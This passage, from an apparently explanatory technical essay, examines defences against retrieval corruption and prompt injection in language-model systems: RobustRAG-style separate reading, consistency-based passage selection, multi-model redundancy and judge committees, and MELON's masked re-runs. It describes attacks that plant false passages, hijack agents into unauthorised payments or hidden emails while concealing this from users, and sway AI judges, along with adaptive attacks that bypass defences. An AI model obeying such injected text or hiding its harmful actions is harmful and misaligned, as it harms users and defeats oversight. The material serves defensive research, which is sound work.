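The same program also trains every model, so a bug or malicious code in it affects them all, and dividing the data doesn't protect against either. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) shows that malicious code can arrive with a downloaded model.

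After training, the models also receive the same inputs, and the certificate does not cover attacks through those inputs. However, a designer can divide retrieved web pages among separate runs, much as training data is divided among the models.

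## Web passages read separately before their answers are combined

A system that answers questions from the web usually puts all the passages it retrieves into one prompt, and the model writes one answer from them. Any false passage is then in the input every time the model runs. If the model instead answers from each passage separately, one false passage can spoil only one of the answers.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, turned this idea into RobustRAG, the first defence with a proven guarantee against corrupted passages.

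### One answer from each passage

RobustRAG has three steps:

1. Split the retrieved passages into groups, normally with one passage in each.
2. Have the model answer the question from each group alone, or write "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant.
3. Combine the answers in a way that limits how much any one of them can contribute.

For multiple-choice questions, the third step is a majority vote. Xiang and colleagues offer two methods for free text, which is harder to compare.

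One method combines the answers by counting keywords. A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one, so repeating a keyword within an answer does not raise its count. The program keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold. The model then writes the final answer from the question and these keywords, without rereading the passages. In the main tests on short answers, the threshold was one fifth of the number of answers other than "I don't know", with a maximum of three.

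Suppose the system retrieves ten passages about the world's highest mountain. The model answers "Everest" from six of them, and three contain nothing relevant. The tenth comes from an attacker and names Fuji. That leaves seven answers to count. The threshold is one fifth of that number, or 1.4, so a keyword must appear in at least two answers. The program keeps "Everest", which appears in six, and drops "Fuji", which appears in one. The attacker could repeat "Fuji" a hundred times or add an instruction to ignore every other source, but the count would still be one. If the model had read all ten passages in one prompt, the same text could have determined the whole answer.

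In the other method, the model predicts each next token separately from each passage, and a program adds up the probabilities and picks the token with the highest total. No probability can exceed 1, so one corrupted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the leading token has 5.2 and the next has 1.1, a single passage cannot reverse their order. In long answers the lead is often small, and the system then uses the token the model would choose without any passages.

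The guarantee uses the same kind of vote counting as the certificate for divided training data. A planted passage pushes the lowest-ranked honest one off the list, so the calculation starts from the nine honest passages that remain. If their answers to a multiple-choice question split 5 to 3, with one "I don't know", the planted passage can only make it 5 to 4. For keywords, a program works out which ones the attacker could add or remove and generates the final answer for every combination. The certificate holds only if all of these answers are right.

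### Results with one corrupted passage in ten

Xiang and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on passages from Google Search. The attacker knew how the whole system worked and could write anything in one passage out of ten.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, Mistral-7B was right 69% of the time with ordinary retrieval and 71% with keyword counting. The certificate guaranteed a right answer to 38% of the questions whatever the attacker wrote, while ordinary retrieval guaranteed none. In the multiple-choice version, RobustRAG was right 81% of the time and the guarantee covered 71% of the questions, so much of the protection seems to be lost when the answers are free text.

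The threshold probably accounts for part of this loss. A keyword that appears once falls below it only if at least six answers count, five of them from honest passages. If only three honest passages produce an answer, the attacker's answer makes four and the threshold falls to 0.8. "Fuji" then passes along with "Everest", and the model has to choose between them, although the honest answers outnumber the false one three to one.

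With ordinary retrieval, an injected instruction made Llama-2-7B give the attacker's answer to 97% of the RealtimeQA questions. RobustRAG's keyword counting reduced that to 12%. Across the tests, attack success rates that had exceeded 90% fell to around 10%, and none was above 15%. RobustRAG protects only the answers, so it doesn't cover actions that a model with tools might take before the answers are combined.

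Reading passages separately took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval. Each prompt was much shorter, which kept the time from rising tenfold.

### Choosing passages that agree

Keyword counting discards most of what the passages contain, which is especially a problem for long answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to decide which passages to trust. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of passages whose answers do not contradict one another and writes the final answer from that set. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked search results. Ten passages have only 1,024 subsets, so a computer can check them all in milliseconds.

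If the contradiction checks were perfect, the method would select exactly the honest passages whenever they formed a majority. The honest passages agree with one another, so they form a consistent set. Any consistent set that includes a malicious passage must leave out all the honest ones, so it is smaller.

Real checks make mistakes. Shen and colleagues simulated a checker that wrongly reported contradictions in 5% of pairs of honest passages and missed 20% or 40% of the real contradictions between honest and malicious passages. The selected set rarely included a malicious passage as long as no more than about three of ten passages, or seven of twenty, were malicious.

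With GPT-4o-mini and ten passages, the method kept nearly all the accuracy of ordinary retrieval and resisted injected instructions better:

| Test and method | No attack | Attack in the top result | Attack in the tenth result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, ordinary retrieval | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RealtimeQA, RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| RealtimeQA, ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
| Biographies, ordinary retrieval | 81 | 66 | 10 |
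| Biographies, RobustRAG | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80 | 78 | 79 |

The RealtimeQA figures are accuracies, and the biography figures are quality scores out of 100.

For longer lists, Shen and colleagues give search rank more influence. From 50 results, the system draws 20 random pairs of passages, answers the question from each pair, and looks for the largest set of pairs whose answers are consistent. In each draw, a result is 10% less likely to be chosen than the one ranked just above it, so the top result is about 175 times as likely to be chosen as the last. GPT-4o-mini scored 77% on RealtimeQA both with no attack and with an attack in the last result, but 69% with an attack in the top result.

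A passage's search rank is useful evidence only if attackers find it hard to rank highly. Shen and colleagues argue that it is hard, because search engines have fought spam for more than two decades. But many systems that search their own collections rank passages mainly by how closely the text matches the question, and an attacker can write text to match. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) planted articles in a news collection and had a language model rate each article's relevance from 1 to 6. The planted articles averaged 5.8 and the genuine ones 3.4, so weighting articles by this kind of ranking would favor the attacker.

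*ReliabilityRAG* also puts the selected passages back into one prompt. If a malicious passage gets through the selection, it can again affect the whole answer.

### When few passages contain the answer

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) found separate reading much less effective. For each question, Qian planted one false passage in a collection of 361,000. With ordinary retrieval, Llama-2-7B endorsed the false answer to 57.5% of the questions. Answering from each passage separately and taking a majority vote lowered this only to 38.2% with five passages and 31.4% with ten.

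Planted passages can win a vote even when they are a minority, because many of the other passages may not answer the question. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, in which the system retrieved five passages for a question about how many seasons the television series *The O.C.* had. The correct answer is four, but two planted passages claimed five. One genuine passage only mentioned a catchphrase from the series, and the other two were about pepper spray, whose active ingredient is also called "OC". A vote among the passages that answered the question would have been two to none for five seasons.

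Xiang and colleagues state that this requires honest passages that answer the question to outnumber malicious ones. Their tests used Google results for questions about well-covered news, so several of the ten pages probably contained the answer. A collection in which each fact appears once or twice offers much less protection, even if nearly all its passages are honest. Retrieving ten passages instead of five helps because it may bring in more honest answers while the attacker still has one, which fits Qian's results.

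Part of the attack success rate that remained in Qian's test may also come from how the test measured success. The language model that graded the answers counted 21.3% of the attacks as successful even when the planted passage contained no false claim. Subtracting this baseline leaves an effect of about 36 percentage points for ordinary retrieval, 17 with five passages read separately and 10 with ten. The subtraction is rough, because Qian measured the baseline only with ordinary retrieval, but it suggests that separate reading removed more than half of the attack's effect.

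Another test supports the less favourable reading. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), an attack with one planted passage still succeeded against a defence modelled on RobustRAG 43% of the time on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, 39% on HotpotQA and 20% on MS MARCO.

### When one party publishes many pages

An attacker who can publish one page can usually publish several. Wei and colleagues planted between one and five false passages per question, written by a mixture of attack methods, and had Llama-3.1-8B answer from the top five results. On Natural Questions, the attacker's answer won this often:

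| Planted passages | Ordinary retrieval | RobustRAG | ShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 15% | 3% |
| 2 | 32% | 30% | 3% |
| 3 | 41% | 40% | 5% |
| 4 | 55% | 50% | 4% |
| 5 | 64% | 58% | 5% |

With two or more planted passages, RobustRAG was barely better than ordinary retrieval. This agrees with the theory and with Xiang and colleagues' own tests, in which certified accuracy fell to zero once the attacker controlled five of the ten passages.

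ShieldRAG, which Wei and colleagues designed, also begins by answering from each passage separately. It then adds each answer to the question and searches again, rather than counting the answers as votes. The new search leaves out the passages it has already used. The model then extracts the claims that the new passages support, writes down information about the subject from its training, and answers from both. The process takes nearly five times as long as ordinary retrieval.

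The low success rates in the table are due in large part to what the model already knew. Without retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B answered 81% of the Natural Questions correctly, while ShieldRAG scored 77% with five planted passages. On MS MARCO, the figures were 82% and 80%. Ignoring the collection would therefore have worked about as well under a heavy attack. With no planted passages, ShieldRAG was more accurate than the model alone (87% against 81% on Natural Questions), so the retrieved passages do add information.

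This protection would probably be weaker for questions about recent events or a company's own files, where the model has little knowledge to draw on. The second search still returned at least one planted passage for 58% of the Natural Questions when five were planted per question. When attackers adapted their passages to ShieldRAG's filter, their success rate on HotpotQA rose from 20% to 27%.

News forecasting shows how the defence fails as the number of planted articles grows. Lu and Zhang asked models for the probability of future events, using articles from a collection of 17.4 million. They took forecasts that started on one side of 50% and counted how often planted articles moved them to the other. To test separate reading, they had the model make one forecast from each article and one without any, and the system took the median.

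| Planted articles | Ordinary retrieval | Separate forecasts, median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 18% |
| 5 | 74% | 52% |

When the researchers simply repeated the forecasts, about 12% crossed 50% by chance, so the defence nearly eliminated the effect of a single planted article. But when five of about seven forecasts come from planted articles, the median is usually one of the attacker's. The median followed the two frozen sensors on flight 888T for the same reason.

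Even with no attack, reading the articles separately improved the forecasts slightly, because these small models became too confident that an event would happen when they read many articles together.

Adding filters may not help if they all compare the retrieved passages with one another. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out that defence layers that judge the retrieved set as a whole can all fail in the same way, so they do not provide independent protection. Once planted passages dominate the set, a filter that looks for outliers may remove the genuine ones.

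### When several pages copy one source

Copied pages add votes without adding evidence. If a news agency reports a wrong date and eight websites reprint it, a system that reads the pages separately gets eight matching wrong answers, even though nobody intended to deceive. The same problem arises when three working computers read one broken sensor.

Near-identical copies are easy to find and remove. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, compared them with reworded versions of the same false claim. A filter that flagged passages sharing at least 60% of their distinct words caught every group of copies but none of the reworded groups. Comparing meanings instead caught 86% of the reworded groups at one setting, while flagging 1.8% of legitimate pairs on the same topic. A more sensitive setting caught 99% but flagged 12% of the legitimate pairs.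 Such false alarms could remove real corroboration, because two legitimate pages that independently confirm a fact also resemble each other.

Rewording the planted passages also made their claim more persuasive. Lee and Kim gave Qwen2.5-72B ten passages in one prompt, six of them planted and two containing the right answer. The model gave the attacker's answer to 4.0% of questions when the six were copies of one another and to 22.8% when their wording differed. Even with copies, it answered only 16% of questions correctly, and mostly declined to answer or gave some other wrong answer.

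Lee and Kim did not test separate reading, but it would remove one of these effects, because a model that reads each passage alone cannot notice that the passages are suspiciously alike. Six copies would get six votes however they were worded, so a designer has to remove duplicates before the vote.

### When no single passage is enough

Some answers require facts from several pages. To say which of two bands formed first, a model needs both founding dates, which may be on different pages. If they are, a model that reads each page alone can only answer "I don't know" or guess.

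HotpotQA questions require combining facts from different passages. In Wei and colleagues' tests with no malicious passages planted, RobustRAG lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on HotpotQA from 81% to 43%. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on both Natural Questions and MS MARCO.

Larger groups help only a little. If the system divides ten randomly ranked passages into five pairs, two particular passages have a one in nine chance of being paired. Two groups of five would raise the chance of their being grouped together to four in nine, but one corrupted passage could then spoil half the answers. If the two groups disagreed, the system could not tell which was right, just as a navigator cannot when two chronometers disagree. Larger groups can be a good compromise for easier questions. With the probability method, groups of three eliminated Mistral-7B's seven-point accuracy loss on RealtimeQA but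 weakened the guarantee.

Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simple ones and taking a separate vote on each. This would let the system use both bands' pages, but the final answer would be correct only if every vote was correct. The attacker could target the fact with the fewest honest pages.

### Counting sources instead of pages

All these votes count pages, but an attacker may be limited instead by the number of independent publishers it can control or imitate. If an attacker owns six of ten retrieved pages and four unrelated publishers own one each, the attacker wins 6 to 4 when pages are counted but loses 4 to 1 when publishers are counted.

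A designer could have RobustRAG group passages by publisher instead of by rank. Its guarantee would then cover a set number of corrupted publishers instead of corrupted pages, as with training data grouped by contractor. The search step would also need to limit the passages from each publisher, because one site could otherwise fill all ten places and leave no other publishers to outvote it.

This depends on reliable information about where each page came from. Lu and Zhang tested a simple version that accepted only articles from the 2,000 most frequent publishers in their collection. Five planted articles from obscure publishers then moved 14% of forecasts from one side of 50% to the other, about as many as would cross by chance. The share rose to 77% when the same articles carried the names of accepted publishers, because the collection stored whatever publisher name an article supplied.

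Asking the model to judge the publisher would not have solved the problem, because the planted articles moved the average forecast by about 21 percentage points whether their labels named major news agencies or obscure websites. Lu and Zhang conclude that a program outside the model has to enforce the rule, using evidence that an attacker cannot forge, such as signed news feeds or verified web domains. Researchers have studied such defenses much less than attacks. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts 64 papers mainly about attacks and only four mainly about protecting the stored documents or tracing answers back to them. One of the four describes a method that attaches cryptographic proof of the path from evidence to answer.

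A verified domain identifies a website but not its owner, and one party can register many domains cheaply. A list of accepted publishers makes new identities harder to obtain, and in Lu and Zhang's test it did not reduce accuracy on clean data. But it excludes small and new sites, which may be the only ones that cover a specialised subject.

Signatures do not reveal copying either. Ten newspapers can each sign the same agency report, and all ten signatures will be valid. To count them as one source, a system would have to trace the claim to its origin, which is difficult when articles do not cite the report they rewrote. If the system finds only one source, it cannot check the claim by voting, but it can tell the user so.

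## The same injected instructions tried on many models

Reading web pages separately limits how many answers one page can affect, but an agent often has to act on a single text, such as one email or one bug report. A designer can still add redundancy by giving that text to several different models. This helps only if instructions that hijack one model usually fail on the others.

The best evidence comes from a public competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, held with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI security institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models from nine developers, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

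### Hijacking an agent without the user noticing

The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. The agent called tools in 18 of them, for example for a shop or a bank, worked on code in 15, and operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard in eight. Each scenario fixed the user's request, where a participant could insert text, and the harmful action the participant had to cause. In one, the user asked which emails were urgent. The participant controlled a marketing email and had to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

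In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final reply, mainly on whether it gave the user any sign of the attack. Dziemian and colleagues added this second check because users tend to read only the final reply, and the log of an agent's actions is often too long to inspect.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are much lower than the rates of harmful action because an attempt counted as a success only if the model's reply also hid the attack. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply hid the attack in about 53% of those cases (0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085). Opus hid the attack in 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action, so it must have taken that action in about 2% of attempts.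 A voter that compares agents' actions would have to handle that 2%, not just the 0.5%, because an unauthorised payment does the same damage whether or not the reply mentions it.

The rates are also averages over all scenarios. Participants successfully attacked Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds and Gemini in all 37. For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

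Some of the rules favoured the attackers, who could see the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action to aim for. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters they normally place around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, because the rates average over participants of very different skill, and an expert might succeed more often.

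### Attacks on strong models work on weak ones

After the competition, the researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on all 13 models and two others. How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had originally beaten:

| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% or more | 44–81% |
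| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

The top left figure is below 100% because an attack that works once may fail when repeated on the same model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus therefore worked on some other models about as reliably as on Opus itself. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the American institute CAISI, also emphasises that attacks on robust models transferred to weaker ones but not the other way around.

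The transfer rates may have been inflated because participants could reuse on one model what had worked on another. If someone beat three weak models and then beat Opus with the same text, that text counted as an attack on Opus, and its later "transfer" to the three weak models was to be expected. Only 44 of the selected attacks had beaten Opus, so even if they were independent, the 44% would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

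Still, one person can successfully attack many models. A single participant wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that between 15% and 50% of attacks transferred in earlier Gray Swan tests.

### What a second model adds

Suppose attacks fool model A 0.5% of the time and model B 2% of the time, and an agent acts only if both models choose the same action. If the models failed independently, an attack would fool both 0.5% × 2% = 0.01% of the time. If 60% of the attacks that fool A also fool B, the rate is 0.5% × 60% = 0.3%, thirty times higher.

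The correlation between the two models' failures in this example is only about 0.29, but when failures are rare, even a modest correlation produces far more joint failures than independence would. An attacker who keeps trying new texts would need about 200 attempts on average to fool A and about 330 to fool both models. If the models failed independently, fooling both would take 10,000 attempts on average.

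Adding B therefore removes only 40% of the successful attacks. Replacing A with a model that is fooled half as often would remove 50%, without the cost of running two models or the delays when they disagree.

The same example also explains much of the asymmetry in the transfer results. Out of 10,000 attacks, 50 fool A, 200 fool B and 30 fool both. That is 60% of the attacks that fool A but only 15% of those that fool B. In general, if both models face the same attacks,

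(share of A's attacks that fool B) / (share of B's attacks that fool A) = (B's failure rate) / (A's failure rate).

Gemini's failure rate was 17 times that of Opus. If 60% of the attacks that succeeded against Opus also worked on Gemini, only about 3.5% of those that succeeded against Gemini would work on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. They may be right, but the asymmetry is weak evidence for this, because a large difference in failure rates would produce a similar pattern anyway. This calculation applies only roughly to the competition, because participants did not try every attack on every model.

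### Newer models

The 13 models are now old. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results from July for newer ones, on a test that The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributes to Gray Swan:

| Model | Attack succeeds on one attempt | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts | The same, if attempts were independent |
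|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵, where p is the success rate on one attempt. Correlation between attempts helps the defender here. If one attempt fails, the next is more likely to fail too, presumably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

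The success rate on one attempt fell by 60% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, a larger drop than the second model produced in the example above. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on this benchmark.

But *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that newer or more capable models were not consistently safer. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

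Rankings also depend on who wrote the attacks. In Gray Swan's test, attacks on the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9% of cases. The order was reversed in OpenAI's own tests of instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material, where attacks succeeded at average rates of 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The strongest model against one set of attacks may be the weakest against another, which is a reason to use more than one model.

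All these figures are for single models, so they don't show whether the same attacks still work on the newest models. Later competitions may help answer that. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes a round that ran until 2 November with $300,000 in prizes, compared with $40,000 for the one Dziemian and colleagues analysed.

### Committees of AI judges

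A designer can also keep a single agent and have other models judge its work. An AI judge is a language model that scores, ranks or chooses between pieces of text. Developers use them to mark essays, review code and compare chatbots. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers can target judges too, because the text a judge assesses may contain instructions to it.

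*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) tested attacks on five judges: three open-weight models and two leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. An attack succeeded if it moved the judge's score by at least two points or reversed its choice between two answers. The strongest of four types of attack succeeded 43% to 74% of the time, depending on the judge.

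Depending on the type of attack, 50.5% to 62.6% of the injected instructions that worked on one open judge model also worked on another. The rate was 22% to 35% from open to commercial models and 21% to 32% between the two commercial models. The commercial models were harder to fool to begin with, which explains at least part of the difference.

Maloyan and Namiot then had committees of judges vote. Committees with a mixture of architectures resisted attacks significantly better than committees with only one, just as models from different families share fewer errors on ordinary questions. Against the strongest attack, the results were:

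| Judge or committee | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, the weakest judge | 73.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus, the strongest judge | 42.9% |
| Five mixed models | 26.8% |
| Seven mixed models | 19.3% |

Using seven judges instead of Claude 3 Opus alone cut the success rate by a little more than half, from 42.9% to 19.3%. Maloyan later emphasised the fall from 73.8% to 19.3%, but the comparison with Claude 3 Opus is fairer because a designer could have used that model alone.

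The attacks' 26.8% success rate against committees is lower than the transfer rates suggest. Suppose the five named judges form a committee and an attack on Gemma-3-4B succeeds 73.8% of the time. If successful attacks transfer independently to the two other open models at 58.3% each and to the two commercial models at 35.2% each, they will also succeed on at least two of those four models in 64% of cases. The attack would then win the vote at least 47% of the time (0.738 × 0.64). The actual committees may have included stronger models, since the paper names only five judges and at least two members of a committee of seven different models are therefore unknown.

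The voting rule may explain part of the gain from five judges to seven. A decision needed at least 60% agreement, which meant three votes in a committee of five but five votes in a committee of seven, because four out of seven is only 57%. Some attacks that swayed four of the seven judges may therefore have produced no decision.

### Choosing a voting rule

The rule matters more when a committee decides whether an agent may act. Suppose that three judges examine each action and answer "approve", "object" or "unsure". The designer could choose among these rules:

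- **Majority:** the agent acts if at least two judges approve.
- **Unanimity before acting:** the agent acts only if all three approve, so one "unsure" is enough to stop it.
- **Stopping on any objection:** the agent acts unless a judge objects, so "unsure" does not stop it.

If the judges could answer only yes or no, the last two rules would be the same.

Suppose each of three judges approves 10% of the harmful actions that injections cause, is unsure about 10% and objects to 80%. For legitimate actions, the figures are 95%, 4% and 1%. If the judges err independently, the voting formula gives a 2.8% chance that a majority approves a harmful action. The chance that all three approve it is 0.1³ = 0.1%, and the chance that nobody objects is 0.2³ = 0.8%.

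Suppose instead that all three judges approve the same 6% of the harmful actions and err independently on the rest, while each judge's overall rates stay the same. An attack that fools one judge would then have about a 62% chance of fooling another, which is close to the highest transfer rate between the open models.

| Rule | Attacks missed, independent errors | Attacks missed, shared errors | Legitimate actions blocked |
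|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, who must approve | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| Unanimity before acting | 0.1% | 6.0% | 14% |
| Stopping on any objection | 0.8% | 6.3% | 3.0% |

When errors are independent, a majority vote misses 28 times as many attacks as a rule that requires unanimous approval. The two rules are almost equally safe when errors are shared, but requiring unanimity still blocks about twenty times as much legitimate work.

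If ten actions in 10,000 are harmful, switching from majority to unanimity blocks about 1,350 more legitimate actions. For each additional attack stopped, about 5,000 legitimate actions are blocked if the judges' errors on attacks are independent, and about 28,000 if they share those errors. The last column of the table assumes that the judges' errors on legitimate actions are independent. If they tend to make mistakes on the same ones, unanimity would block fewer.

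A designer can use different voting rules for different actions. Requiring unanimity may be worthwhile for payments and file deletions, which are hard to reverse and make up a small part of most agents' work, while a majority may be enough for a draft that the user will read anyway. Maloyan proposes sending cases with low agreement to a person. If that includes every vote that isn't unanimous, the person would have to review the 14% of legitimate actions that unanimity blocks.

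Under either of the stricter rules, an attacker can also block a legitimate action by influencing one judge instead of two. This is realistic, since Maloyan and Namiot describe a public contest on Kaggle, a data science competition site, in which participants wrote essays to make AI judges disagree as much as possible, and many found ways to do it.

Changing the rule cannot remove errors that all the judges share, but changing what they read might. A judge that sees only the user's request and the proposed action never reads the attacker's email, so instructions in the email can reach the judge only if the agent copies them into the action. But this judge also knows less. It can object to a payment the user never asked for, but if the user asked the agent to pay an invoice, the judge can't check the amount without reading the invoice.

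## Two runs of one agent compared, and a plan that untrusted text cannot change

Two defences from 2025 also withhold part of the input from one model or run. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request, but with the attacker's text still in the input. CaMeL never shows the attacker's text to the model that reads the user's request and plans the agent's actions.

### Running the agent again without the user's request

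*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that an agent's next action normally depends on what the user asked for. Once an injected instruction has taken over, the action depends mostly on the text that contains the instruction, so the agent would probably do the same thing if the user had asked for something else.

MELON tests for this before each action:

1. The agent chooses its next tool calls as usual but does not carry them out yet.
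2. The same model runs again with a neutral task in place of the user's request. The task is to summarise everything the tools have returned so far and to follow any instructions in it. Zhu and colleagues call this the masked run.
3. A program compares the agent's calls with all the calls that the masked run has made, at this step or earlier. If any two are similar enough, it raises an alarm and stops the agent.

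To measure similarity, the program turns each call into a short description and has an embedding model convert the description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For a call with vector c from the normal run and a call with vector h from the masked run,

similarity = (c · h) / (|c| |h|),

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The alarm sounds above 0.8. For emails the program compares only the recipients, and for payments only the recipient and the amount, so a difference in the wording of a message cannot hide a match. It keeps the earlier masked calls because the normal run may finish part of the user's task before it obeys the injection.

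Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the day's messages, and one message contains an instruction to send a bank statement to an outside address. If the instruction hijacks the assistant, the normal run calls the email tool with that address. The masked run, which has no other task, makes the same call, and the match triggers an alarm before the email is sent. If the assistant ignores the instruction in the normal run, only the masked run makes the call, so there is no match and the user gets the summary.

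MELON's two runs have different tasks and should behave differently, so agreement between them suggests that the text they share is controlling both. MELON's alarm is therefore triggered by a common-mode failure, which would defeat a vote because voting counts agreement as evidence that the channels are right.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. The attack figures are averages over four fixed types of injection:

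| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, MELON | Tasks completed without attack, no defence | Tasks completed without attack, MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 0.2% | 80% | 68% |
| o3-mini | 15.8% | 1.0% | 58% | 51% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.5% | 1.3% | 75% | 64% |

The second run roughly doubles the number of model calls. An alarm ends the task, so an attacker who cannot hijack the agent can still prevent it from finishing. Against the type of injection that worked best on GPT-4o, MELON lowered attack success from 51% to 1%, but the share of user tasks completed fell from 54% to 33%.

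Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed and found that 73% worked through the agent's reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. Such an attack needs no tool call, so it gave MELON nothing to compare.

### Both runs read the attacker's text

The attacker's text enters both runs, so it influences both results. MELON works only if text that hijacks the normal run also makes the masked run act in much the same way. That was true of the fixed injections in the original test, but an attacker who knows about the defence has a reason to look for text that hijacks only the normal run. Using a different model for the masked run would not fix this. Many injections work on more than one model, and if one worked only on the model in the normal run, the two runs would differ, which MELON treats as safe.

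Zhu and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee, for a version with n masked runs that each have a different neutral task, such as checking grammar. The program averages the n similarity scores and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold θ. If the scores are independent and their expected value during an attack is μ, the chance of missing the attack is at most

exp(−2n(μ − θ)²).

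With 100 runs, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, this is e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. But all 100 runs read the attacker's text, and μ depends on that text. If an attacker finds a text for which μ is 0.3, then by the same formula the detector misses it at least 99.97% of the time. Adding runs then makes a wrong result more likely, as adding samples does when a false passage misleads most of them.

Adaptive attackers later got past MELON and most of the other published defences that researchers tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller test on Qwen3-4B that included MELON.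 MELON was among the strongest defences against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks on that group succeeded up to 50% of the time. The test used only 40 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable, so the rate would probably be lower on a typical mix.

New attacks sometimes got past MELON even though nobody had adapted them to it. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that none of its selected older cases worked on a recent model, with or without a defence. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence and 20% with MELON, so MELON showed no benefit. The difference may be a single case, since all the published rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases.

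### False alarms when attacks are rare

MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 ordinary tasks, or 9.28%. Zhu and colleagues explain that all nine asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page or a bill that names the account to pay. They count these alarms as warnings about a real risk, since nobody had checked the instructions. That is fair for the web page, but paying a bill is a normal request, and users will probably switch the defence off if it keeps blocking their payments. *MetaPI* (2026) adapted MELON to particular benchmarks to reduce its false alarms.

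A benchmark with 629 attacks and 97 ordinary tasks also hides how often false alarms would occur in use, where nearly everything an agent reads is harmless. Suppose that one document in 10,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 99% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million documents, 100 are malicious and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. The share of alarms that are right is

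99 / (99 + 9,999) = 0.0098,

or about 1 in 100. Catching all 100 malicious documents instead of 99 would barely change this. A lower false-alarm rate makes much more difference:

| Harmless documents flagged | False alarms per million documents | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1 in 102 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 2 |

For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the attack rate. The attack rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and the true rate will differ between, say, a company's own files and the open web.

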